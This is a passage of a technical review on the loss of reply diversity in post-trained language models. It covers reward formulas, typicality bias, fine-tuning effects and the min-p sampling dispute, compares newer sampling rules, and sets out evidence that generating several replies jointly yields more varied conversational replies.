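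This kind of reward can therefore make a model more accurate without making its correct answers less varied. It also doesn't make rare correct answers more frequent relative to common ones. If the reference model writes one correct solution 99 times as often as another, the trained model will too, however small β is.

Training can reduce diversity more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With equal rewards, every run but one ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula can't explain a run that settled on 2, because equal rewards shouldn't reverse the starting preference. Adjusting the rewards to favour the rarer number kept both in use in many runs.

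Chance during training may explain the rest. A model learns only from the replies it happens to sample, so whichever number comes up more often early on gets more reinforcement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards narrower replies to the goal of maximising average reward, and finds that the KL penalty works against that pressure.

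#### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that the exponential is never zero, so any reply the reference model could give keeps some probability.

The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ over what counts as collapse. In the table above, the weaker reply at β = 0.01 still has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Someone who asks ten times will almost certainly never see it, which is a collapse for a user who wants variety.

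#### How much of the loss does this explain?

The derivation describes a perfectly trained model, and real training stops well short of that. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real chat messages with two standard reinforcement learning methods. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of distinct replies fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and to 3.88 with the other. Lexical diversity rose, as it did for many of the Olmo tasks.

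The formula also applies to only part of Olmo's post-training. It applies to DPO, which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. DPO removed 23% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line. Supervised fine-tuning, where the largest losses occurred, uses no reward. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the formula, taken literally, would predict an extreme concentration on the replies with the highest reward. Yet Think became slightly more varied at that stage.

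### A preference for familiar text

Rewards might also favour common replies because raters like text that feels familiar, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

As a stand-in for familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives a reply. The reward is then the reply's true usefulness plus a bonus for being typical:

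R(y) = usefulness(y) + α × ln ref(y)

They add a noise term, which cancels out. If α is above 0, the more typical of two equally useful replies gets the higher reward. Putting this reward into the solution for p(y) adds a factor of exp([α / β] × ln ref(y)), which is the same as ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Together with the ref(y) already there, this gives:

p(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(y) / β)

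The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. A power above 1 makes likely replies more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

Suppose the reference model chooses between two equally good jokes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31.

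| Exponent | More familiar joke | Less familiar joke |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature, except that it acts on whole replies. It can occur even when replies don't differ in quality, so it could matter most for jokes and stories, where many replies are about equally good.

#### Estimating the bias

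Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. For each reply, they computed the average log-probability per token under a base model. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to see whether the difference between the two replies' averages predicted which one people rated as more helpful.

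A reply's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as its relative typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The estimates were a little lower, at 0.46 and 0.49, when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

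They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The preferred reply was the more typical one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. These figures don't separate typicality from quality, and in one of the datasets the preferences came from GPT-4, not people.

Even in HelpSteer, two replies with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness. Clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for better text.

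The units also don't match, because the derivation uses the probability of a whole reply and the estimate uses the average per token. For replies of equal length, the per-token α of 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the formula. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7 for a one-token answer such as "Lima", but only about 1.03 for 200-token replies, which would leave the 60/40 split almost unchanged. The data are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that it strongly affects long replies.

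The ratings show that raters tend to prefer typical text. Zhang and colleagues have so far only derived the claim that this preference makes models less varied. They didn't test it by training one model on biased preferences and another on corrected ones. The bias also can't directly explain the diversity lost in supervised fine-tuning, because in both Olmo and Tulu that loss came before any training on preferences. It might contribute indirectly if the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had learned the bias from their own raters.

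### Too few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make the example replies as probable as possible. The model does this best by matching the spread of replies in the training data, which means dropping any kind of reply the data leave out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a simplified model made of several bell-shaped distributions. If the training data come from only some of those distributions, the weights of the others fall to exactly zero.

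Suppose a base model spreads its metaphors for time evenly over ten ideas. One teacher always writes about a river, and a second writes about a river half the time and a thief the other half. If each supplies half the training data, the best-fitting model will write "river" 75% of the time and "thief" 25%. The effective number of ideas falls from ten to about 1.8.

Adding teachers may not be enough to keep replies varied if each prompt still has only one example reply. A model that could fit the data perfectly would learn to give only that reply. Real models don't fit the data perfectly, and they generalize across prompts, so they can learn some variety from different replies to similar prompts.

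The large fall in diversity during Think's fine-tuning fits this account, since nearly all of its examples came from two teachers. But the comparison with Instruct doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because the two lines also had different starting points and kinds of examples, and only Think's examples contained written reasoning. A proper test would be to fine-tune the same base model several times on the same prompts, changing only how many teachers wrote the replies.

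Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers, but the Think and Instruct lines finished with similar diversity, at 38% and 34% of the base model's. Broader fine-tuning data delayed the loss of diversity in the Instruct line, but DPO then removed much of what the data had preserved.

### The format of a reply

Chat software surrounds each message with a template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Post-training examples normally include these markers, so the markers could become a cue for the assistant's usual way of answering. Zhang et al. and Karouzos et al. both cite *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) as evidence that chat templates reduce diversity. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to give one trained model the same request with and without the markers, since a base model and an assistant also differ in their weights.

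Written reasoning is another possible cause, since writing the same plan each time might lead to the same answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models skip their reasoning and answer at once. Average semantic diversity rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, far below the base model's 0.32, so most of the narrowing must come from the trained weights.

Skipping the reasoning raised diversity on all three summarising tasks, so their conclusion that it never restored diversity is too strong. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred 38% of the finished Think model's Reddit summaries to the reference ones when the model reasoned, and 13% when it didn't. Some of the recovered variety may therefore just be poor summaries.

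### Can the model still give the other replies?

A narrow default is less of a problem if the user can easily get something else. For example, a chatbot that knows nothing about the user can reasonably suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it switches once the user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, where a model's ordinary replies concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of steerability, where the model also becomes worse at following instructions to take a different one.

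To study both, they used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that reflected opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose the same side every time. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each side of six value pairs, which gave 12 runs per model. They set aside all questions about work and family for testing.

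Default collapse occurred early in the first pass through the training data, when the models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all the test questions, including those about work and family. The preference also appeared in their open-ended answers, although their training used only multiple-choice questions.

The models also became harder to steer. At first they could take either side when instructed, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other. This happened with supervised fine-tuning on all three models, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1. With DPO and reinforcement learning, a weaker KL penalty made the models even harder to steer. Steerability declined later in free-form answers, so some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from a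 list.

This is direct experimental evidence that one-sided training causes both problems. It doesn't show how large they are in commercial chatbots, whose training combines many goals and is seldom so consistently one-sided. A request for a joke or a city also differs from a question about values, because there may be no opposing view to suppress. Zhang and colleagues recovered part of the lost variety in creative writing by prompting for several replies with their probabilities, so ordinary assistants evidently keep some of their alternative replies.

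A model that fails to take the other side may be refusing to, or it may no longer be able to tell which answer represents that side. Dierking and colleagues tested this by showing the models a description of one set of values and asking which answer matched it. In most cases where steering failed, the models also got this question wrong. Only a small share of the failures came from models refusing to follow an instruction they could match to an answer. Further fine-tuning on only these matching questions restored much of the lost steerability and left the models' default preferences mostly unchanged.

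## Can temperature and token cut-offs add diversity without losing relevance?

Post-training makes many good replies unlikely without removing them, so changing how the software picks tokens might make them appear more often. A higher temperature makes replies more varied, but it also makes bad tokens more likely. Cut-off rules can exclude those tokens, though they usually exclude some good ones too.

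Banayeeanzade and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of why. Alongside validity, the share of replies that are acceptable, they measure diversity:

diversity = effective number of acceptable replies ÷ number of acceptable replies

Suppose a model is asked for a random US state. Half of its valid answers are California, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 49 states. The effective number of states is 14, so the diversity is 14 ÷ 50, or 0.28. If one answer in ten isn't a state at all, validity is 0.9, but diversity is still 0.28 because it is calculated from valid answers only.

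The explanation rests on two faults in the next-token probabilities. A token is acceptable if at least one acceptable reply continues from it. Order miscalibration means some acceptable tokens rank below unacceptable ones. Temperature can't fix this because it never changes the ranking, and a cut-off can't because it always keeps the highest-ranked tokens. Shape miscalibration means the probabilities aren't proportional to the number of acceptable replies that continue from each token. If the prompt asks for a US state, four of the 50 acceptable replies start with "New", so a model without this fault would give "New" 8% of the probability and "Texas" 2%.

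### Good tokens below bad ones

To see how tokens rank, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-35B for a short story and looked at what could follow the opening "In". They forced the model to use a particular token, let it finish the story greedily, and had a language model score the result from 1 to 10. They treated a token as acceptable if the story scored at least 9. These are some of the results:

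| Rank of the token | How the story began | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In 2045, the last library was" | 10 |
| 43 | "Inedible, the clock on the wall" | 8 |
| 208 | "Ineeded to write a story" | 7 |
| 507 | "Inebriated by the scent of rain" | 10 |
| 35,007 | "In Darth Vader's castle" | 10 |
| 42,273 | "In cartoons, the sky is always blue" | 10 |

A cut-off low enough to allow the cartoons also allows "Ineeded". Keeping only the top 40 tokens excludes the cartoons, Darth Vader and "Ineeded".

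These labels are less certain because the judge matched human labels for about 81% of 100 texts and agreed with GPT-5.4 only 73% of the time. Random judging mistakes would make even a perfectly ordered model look disordered, so the true mixing is probably somewhat less than measured. The greedy endings seem to matter little, since the results barely changed when the researchers sampled ten endings per token instead.

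They also tested how well any cut-off could do over three consecutive tokens, using prompts from NoveltyBench. For each cut-off, they measured precision, the share of kept tokens that are acceptable, and recall, the share of acceptable continuations that remain reachable. Even with the best cut-offs, improving one meant reducing the other, and the trade-off got worse with each token. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did only slightly better overall. With precision fixed at 0.8, recall stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

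### How small losses compound

A cut-off can remove good continuations at each token of a reply, and the losses compound. If it keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten branching steps, about 11% of the good replies remain (0.8^10). After 20 steps, about 1% remain.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Their theorem concerns hard steps, where any cut-off strict enough to keep out nearly all bad tokens also discards a fixed share of the good continuations. It assumes that the software picks evenly among the tokens it keeps. The cut-off may change at every step in any way, as long as it keeps the top of the ranking. If a reply has m hard steps, then:

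share of good replies still reachable ≤ exp(−ρ × [m − ln(1 ÷ validity) ÷ η])

Here η is the largest loss of precision that still counts as strict, and ρ is the loss of recall that comes with it, both as logarithms. Suppose that keeping precision at 95% or more always removes at least 20% of the good continuations. Then η is −ln 0.95, or 0.051, and ρ is −ln 0.8, or 0.223. Precision losses multiply across steps, as recall losses do, so a rule that must reach 80% validity can relax at about four steps. At most 28% of the good replies remain reachable with ten hard steps, and at most 0.3% with 30.

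The theorem doesn't establish how common hard steps are in real replies. The measurements suggest they are common, but cover only three tokens in a row. The theorem also counts strings of tokens, not ideas. "You can take it again" and "Take it again when you're ready" are different strings with much the same meaning, so losing one doesn't reduce semantic diversity. A cut-off that removes 89% of the good strings may therefore remove far fewer than 89% of the good ideas.

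### Filtering only the first two tokens

To check whether the lost tokens lead to different texts, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built an oracle, a filter that uses the judge's labels to remove unacceptable tokens regardless of rank. They applied it to only the first two tokens and let the model write the rest normally. For each ordinary rule, they tried a range of temperatures and cut-offs and reported the best diversity with validity of at least 0.8. Embedding diversity is the average cosine distance between texts, and a lower self-BLEU means more varied wording.

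| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.21 |
| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

Two tokens could plausibly make this much difference, since openings tend to be repetitive. The paper cites a set of GPT-4 stories in which 59% start with "Once upon a time".

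The spreads overlap for every pair of methods, so the ranking is tentative. The oracle barely beat top-k in wording. Removing bad tokens may not explain all of the oracle's lead, because the researchers first collected 1,000 acceptable opening tokens and then drew evenly from them, which corrects the shape of the probabilities as well as the order. The oracle also couldn't be used in a chatbot, because it has to write and grade a continuation for each candidate token.

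### A sharp head and a long tail

Ranking tokens in a good order isn't enough on its own. In the models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined, a few tokens take most of the probability, and the rest form a long tail. Each token in the tail is unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and a higher temperature raises all their probabilities at once.

A made-up example shows the effect. One good token has a score of 10, nine other good tokens each have a score of 5, and 50,000 bad tokens each have a score of −5.

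| Temperature | Top token | Nine other good tokens | All bad tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| 2 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

The nine alternatives never get more than about a tenth of the probability. Most of the probability that the top token loses goes to bad tokens.

A second theorem shows that, with temperature alone, the greatest possible diversity at a given validity shrinks exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice. The theorem assumes that all the acceptable tokens rank at the top, that probability falls by a constant ratio from one rank to the next, that every acceptable reply has the same length, and that the number of acceptable tokens at each position doesn't depend on the tokens chosen earlier.

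For example, suppose a model must give one random digit, and 95% of its answers must be digits. If the ratio between the probabilities of consecutive ranks is constant, the most likely digit gets 27% of the valid answers and the least likely gets 2%. The effective number of digits is 7.4 out of ten, so the diversity is 0.74. With the same overall validity, diversity is at most 0.74^3, or 0.40, for a string of three digits and at most 0.05 for ten. As the required validity approaches 100%, each position with a choice at least halves diversity.

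The researchers found that real probabilities fall by a roughly constant ratio at first and more slowly in the tail, and they present the theorem as a simplified explanation. They tested it on tasks where every valid answer is known, so they could calculate validity and diversity exactly, without a judge. When Olmo 3 7B generated strings of two, three and four random digits, the trade-off became steeper as the strings got longer. It was steeper still when the digits had to satisfy a condition on their sum.

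The researchers also used these tasks to separate the two faults. They tested a weaker oracle, which is given the number of acceptable tokens at each step but not which ones they are, and keeps that many from the top of the ranking. When Llama 3.1 8B named a random state, this oracle reached perfect validity and perfect diversity. The model had therefore ranked the states correctly, and ordinary cut-offs failed only because they didn't fall where the states ended. With random digits, the oracle often came close to perfect across four model families. It fell clearly short once the sum mattered, which means that acceptable and unacceptable digits were mixed together in the ranking.

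A developer who knows every valid answer, as in the states task, could have a program pick one at random and wouldn't need a better sampling rule. Open-ended conversation is more like the sum task, because whether a word is acceptable depends on the words before it.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p to make high temperatures usable, and claim that it improves both quality and diversity. Their evidence includes a study in which 54 people rated stories by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 1 to 10. For each setting, everyone read the same three stories and rated their quality and how much they differed. These are the average scores for the settings meant to give high diversity, with quality first and diversity second:

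| Temperature | No cut-off | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

Min-p scored highest every time, but often by very little, and the standard errors are between about 0.15 and 0.3.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, June 2025) disputed nearly all of the evidence for min-p. The first version of the min-p paper had left out the scores for sampling with no cut-off, a third of those collected. It had also pooled every setting into a single test against top-p. One of these settings was a low-diversity condition with top-p at 0.1, which is close to greedy choice because the most likely token is the only one kept whenever it has at least 10% of the probability. Stories from that setting scored only about 2 for diversity,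 which lowered top-p's average.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the high-diversity scores, comparing min-p with each of the two alternatives on quality and on diversity at each of the three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the usual 5% level. But with 12 tests, one or two may well pass by luck, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 12. After the correction, min-p was significantly better in only one test, which compared its quality with that of no cut-off at temperature 3. In their written comments, more raters preferred sampling with no cut-off than preferred min-p.

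They also made the comparison on school maths problems fairer by giving each method the same number of settings to try. They ran base and post-trained versions of nine models at 31 temperatures. Min-p's best scores were largely indistinguishable from the other methods', although it did better on two of 12 models in a rerun with a different prompt format. In the tests with a language model as judge, they found that min-p had been tuned about twice as much as top-p. The min-p paper had reported the better of two results for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the worse of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%).

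#### The reply and a second study

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second human study with complete stories, longer reading times, new settings and a different version of the software. In the revised paper, they maintain that min-p is better on both counts and that the second study reinforces this. They also defend comparing methods at the same temperature, arguing that users commonly choose a particular temperature.

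Schaeffer and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the second study. Min-p led in some conditions, such as the high-diversity setting at temperature 2, but its scores there were lower than at temperature 1. Someone who wants the best and most varied stories would choose temperature 1, where min-p had no clear advantage.

The first study had only one set of three stories per setting, which weakens both readings of it. A method could score well for diversity because of one lucky set, and adding raters wouldn't fix that. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

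The maths results support a narrower claim, that min-p limits the loss of accuracy at high temperatures. With Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5, accuracy on the GSM8K problems was 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But at temperature 0.7 it was about 35% with either, so a user who only wants correct answers would do better to lower the temperature.

A sampling method is better for diversity if it gives more variety at the same level of quality. The reanalysis of the maths scores can't show this because it covered only the highest accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the variety of correct answers, with 20 settings per method, and min-p did better than top-p, but they used one model and one set of maths problems. In the open-ended test by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which also compared methods at their best settings, min-p did better than top-p but worse than top-k, with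 overlapping spreads. Min-p may be a little better than top-p, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best rule. Jiang and colleagues' run with min-p also still produced plenty of repetition.

### Newer rules

Researchers have since proposed rules that set the cut-off differently or turn randomness off at risky moments.

#### Selective temperature

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) switches between greedy choice and a high temperature within the same text. In one example, a model adding up the price of sports gear has written "So the cleats cost". The greedy token, 20, leads to the right total, while sampling 30 leads to a wrong one. Elsewhere in the answer, a different word might do no harm.

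They define the risk of sampling at a given position as:

risk = accuracy with greedy choice from here on − average accuracy if the next token is sampled and the rest are greedy

Calculating this during use would be far too slow, so they train a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations. About 500 training problems are enough. The software picks the most likely token where the predicted risk is high, and samples with min-p at the chosen temperature elsewhere.

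Selective sampling was tested on three sets of maths problems by plotting accuracy against the variety of correct solutions and measuring the area under the curve. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.30, compared with 0.38, 0.40 and 0.25 for min-p. Its classifier can use information that the ranking lacks, which the work on calibration suggests is needed. But variety was measured mainly by distinct-n, and also by counting edits between texts. Both measures depend on wording, so the extra variety may be the same solutions in different words.

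Using this method in a chatbot would require replacing the check for a correct answer with a relevance score. The classifier would reproduce that score's mistakes, and each model would need its own classifier.

#### p-less sampling

Top-p and min-p both need a threshold that somebody has to choose. The rule that Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, propose calculates one from the probabilities themselves:

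threshold = sum of p² over all tokens

The threshold is the chance that two independent draws from the model would give the same token. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, the threshold is 0.25 and all four stay. In the earlier example with Lima, Oslo and Cairo at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the threshold is 0.51, so only Lima stays. At temperature 2, Lima falls to 0.51 and Oslo rises to 0.31, which is still below the new threshold of 0.39. With these scores, Oslo is cut at any temperature.

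On a set of science questions, the diversity score for p-less sampling, based on repeated n-grams, rose only from 0.63 at temperature 0.5 to 0.64 at temperature 2, the same as min-p's. Top-p reached 1.00 but lost accuracy. For stories by Llama 2 7B at temperature 2, a model judge preferred p-less output to ordinary sampling at temperature 1 in 66% of cases, against 49% for min-p and none for top-p. Tan and colleagues generated only one story per prompt, so this test measures quality and can't show whether several stories for the same prompt would have differed.

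#### Min-k sampling

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, look for a cliff in the scores before temperature has any effect. They sort the scores from highest to lowest and give each drop a weight:

weight of drop i = (score i − score i+1) ÷ (highest score − lowest score) ÷ i

The method cuts the token list at the drop in score with the greatest weight. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. If the scores are nearly equal, a fallback keeps a minimum number of tokens.

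Suppose Lima, Oslo and Cairo have scores of 2, 1.9 and 1.8, and the next token has a score of −2. The largest weighted drop comes after Cairo, so the cut falls there and all three cities stay. Temperature divides every score by the same number, so it doesn't move the cut. At temperature 10, each city gets about a third of the probability and all other tokens get none. If the list contained only these three cities, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the cut would come after Lima, and Oslo and Cairo would be excluded at any temperature.

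With this rule, output loses little quality at high temperatures. Llama 3 8B solved 77% of the GSM8K problems at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 10, while with min-p it solved none at temperature 10. On creative writing, a model judge rated min-k output above greedy output 59% of the time at temperature 1 and 53% at temperature 10. Four people compared 200 pairs of texts from min-k and its closest rival, top-nσ, and showed no statistically significant preference.

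Ding and colleagues describe the method as achieving both diversity and quality, but their main results don't measure how much the replies differ. Stable accuracy at temperature 10 could mean that the rule keeps many good tokens and drops the bad ones. It could also mean that the rule often keeps just one token, in which case temperature has no effect. Telling these explanations apart would require counting distinct replies.

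P-less and min-k still keep only the tokens at the top of the model's ranking, so the theorem about order applies to them too. In a case like the US states, they may place the cut-off closer to where the good tokens end. But they can't keep a good token that ranks below a bad one without also keeping the bad one.

### Collapse inside the model

Changing token probabilities may also miss part of the problem. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, study long texts that get stuck, for example by repeating one sentence about "the aestheticization of art". They argue that the repetition is a symptom of the model's internal state becoming trapped in a small region.

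They measure this with the correlation dimension, d. Each token gives one point, whose coordinates are the log-probabilities for the next token, so a text becomes a sequence of points. The share of pairs of points closer together than a distance ε grows roughly in proportion to ε^d. Doubling ε doubles the share if the points lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a plane. When a text starts looping, d falls sharply.

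One experiment held the entropy of the next-token probabilities constant by adjusting the temperature at every token. Texts still collapsed when the entropy was held at a low value. The cause therefore can't simply be that the model's uncertainty shrinks to nothing, which is how some explanations account for the collapse.

Their remedy, Reinforced Mode Regulation, acts on the value cache, the stored numbers through which earlier tokens influence later ones. It weakens directions in which these numbers hardly change, defined as those with a correlation above 0.8 from one token to the next. They had Qwen3-4B-Base continue an encyclopedia article on Heidegger for 1,000 tokens, and counted a text as healthy if its dimension stayed above 8. At temperature 0.7, the remedy raised the share of healthy texts from 8% to 56%. Among healthy texts written at higher temperatures, model judges rated those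 with and without the remedy about equally.

The evidence for an internal cause is somewhat indirect, because the points come from next-token probabilities, not from the value cache. But the remedy acts inside the model, and damping randomly chosen directions instead worked less well.

This kind of collapse also differs from low reply diversity, which appears across separate runs. A model that answers "Valparaíso" in 50 runs isn't stuck in a loop, since each run ends after a few tokens. The remedy weakens patterns within one text and doesn't take other runs into account. It might keep a long story from becoming repetitive, but there is no reason yet to expect it to make ten short replies differ.

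### From stories and sums to conversations

None of these experiments sampled several replies to the same multi-turn conversation. They used maths and science problems, stories, single open-ended prompts, random digits and an encyclopedia article. Du and Tanaka-Ishii leave multi-turn dialogue to future work. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that acceptability in dialogue depends on context and is a matter of degree, which their controlled tasks don't capture. The closest evidence is Tevet and Berant's older finding, based partly on replies to Reddit comments, that temperature mostly changes a reply's form.

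The effects of a cut-off may compound less in short replies than in stories, because a reply like "You can take it again" has only a few branching steps at which good continuations could be discarded. But the opening word matters more in a short reply. After "I failed my driving test today", a model that puts nearly all of its probability on "I'm" will mostly produce condolences, while one that sometimes starts with "What" or "Did" will sometimes ask a question. A moderately higher temperature could help if those words rank near the top. If they rank among thousands of poor openings, the user has to get them another way, such as by telling the chatbot to reply with a question.

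## Does writing several replies together work better than sampling them separately?

Writing several replies together usually works better than sampling them separately when the replies are short. A model repeats itself much less when its earlier replies are in its context, and most of the extra replies still fit the conversation. The method works less well for stories and long lists. Its benefit can also disappear if the software then sends every user the highest-scoring reply.

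### Three ways to get several replies

Suppose a program needs five replies to "I failed my driving test today." It could get them in three ways:

- **Independent sampling:** The program sends the conversation to the model five times and collects one reply from each run.
- **Listing:** The program sends the conversation once and asks for five different replies. The model writes them in a single output, so it has the first two in view when it writes the third.
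- **One-at-a-time generation:** The program asks for one reply, then sends the conversation again with that reply attached and asks for a different one. The fifth request contains the four earlier replies.

Listing and one-at-a-time generation are both forms of joint generation. They change the probability of the second reply:

independent: p(reply 1 | conversation) × p(reply 2 | conversation)

joint: p(reply 1 | conversation) × p(reply 2 | conversation, reply 1)

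If 90% of a model's replies are condolences, two independent replies will both be condolences 81% of the time. When the model writes the replies together, having the first condolence in its context and an instruction to write something different can bring the chance of a second one close to zero.

Writing several replies together makes them differ from one another, but separate sets can still be alike. For example, two users who each ask for ten cities may get the same ten.

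The three methods also differ in speed and in how much input the model processes. Independent samples can be generated in parallel, while one-at-a-time requests must run in sequence, and their prompts grow with each reply. For a conversation of 100 tokens and five replies of 15 tokens each, the model processes 100 input tokens with listing, 500 with independent sampling and 650 with one-at-a-time generation, not counting the instructions. For 50 replies, the totals are 100, 5,000 and 23,375.

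### Earlier ways of forcing variety

Researchers were producing varied sets of replies before models could follow instructions to write several at once. Diverse beam search, introduced in 2016, aims to avoid the near-duplicates that ordinary beam search returns. It splits the candidates into groups, extends the groups in turn, and lowers the score of any token that an earlier group has already chosen at the same position.

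Suppose a model gives the opening "I'm" a probability of 0.9 and "What" a probability of 0.05. Their log-probabilities are −0.11 and −3.00, so the second group will switch to "What" only if the penalty exceeds 2.89. A penalty that large can also make the model choose poor words later in the reply. Because the penalty applies to words rather than meaning, the second group might start with "Oh" and still write another condolence. Sato (2026) notes in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* that methods of this kind generally don't guarantee that the final outputs will differ.

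Another approach is to specify each reply's dialogue act in advance, such as a question or a statement. Lee and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Sakaeda and Kawahara that generated replies this way and then selected one based on how engaging it was. In the driving test example, the question might be "What did you fail on?" and the statement might be "You can take it again." Lee and colleagues consider this approach much more complex to implement than prompting. It also can't distinguish between ideas that share an act, such as the five honeymoon destinations.

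### Five replies to one conversation

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of joint generation in conversation. They first built o2mDial, a dataset of 600 conversations from DailyDialog, with 500 for training and 100 for testing. They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, for a one-sentence reply to each conversation, then edited any replies that were incoherent or not fluent.

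They then had three smaller models write five replies per conversation at temperature 0.7. Besides independent sampling and one-at-a-time generation, they tested three kinds of listing: a plain request for five different replies, a request that also asked the model to explain how each reply differed from the others, and listing by a model fine-tuned on o2mDial. Five native English speakers reviewed 60 sets of replies from each method and counted how many of the five replies in each set expressed different ideas, how many used different wording and how many fitted the conversation. The table gives the averages for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters).

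| Model | Method | Different ideas | Different wording | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Independent sampling | 1.89 | 1.95 | 3.95 |
| TinyLlama | Listing | 3.42 | 3.82 | 3.95 |
| TinyLlama | Listing with explanations | 3.58 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
| TinyLlama | One at a time | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.98 |
| TinyLlama | Listing after fine-tuning | 3.75 | 4.01 | 3.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | Independent sampling | 2.33 | 2.45 | 4.73 |
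| Llama 2 7B | Listing | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Listing with explanations | 4.44 | 4.72 | 4.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | One at a time | 4.58 | 4.73 | 4.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | Listing after fine-tuning | 4.53 | 4.70 | 4.70 |

Every kind of joint generation nearly doubled the number of ideas, and relevance hardly changed. The raters counted ideas and judged relevance separately, so some of the new ideas could have been irrelevant. But even if every irrelevant reply from Llama 2 7B contained a unique idea, one-at-a-time generation would still give 4.58 − 0.15 = 4.43 relevant ideas, compared with at most 2.33 from independent sampling.

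Lee and colleagues describe independently sampled replies as similar in meaning but fairly varied in wording. The claim about wording isn't supported by the human raters' counts, which found an average of only 2.45 different wordings among five replies from Llama 2 7B.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as a different idea. In the paper's sample rating of replies to the honeymoon conversation, the Maldives, Japan and Fiji count as three ideas. In another conversation, a customer learns that French dressing isn't available. In all five of Llama 2 7B's independent replies, the customer asks for a vinaigrette. In its one-at-a-time replies, the customer asks for ranch, balsamic vinaigrette, oil and vinegar, Italian and blue cheese. These replies give the customer more choice, but in all five the customer requests another dressing rather than asking what the restaurant has or suggesting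 a different salad.

The standard for relevance was also low. In the same sample rating, "Are we heading to Fiji? I love the Caribbean" counts as coherent, although Fiji is in the Pacific.

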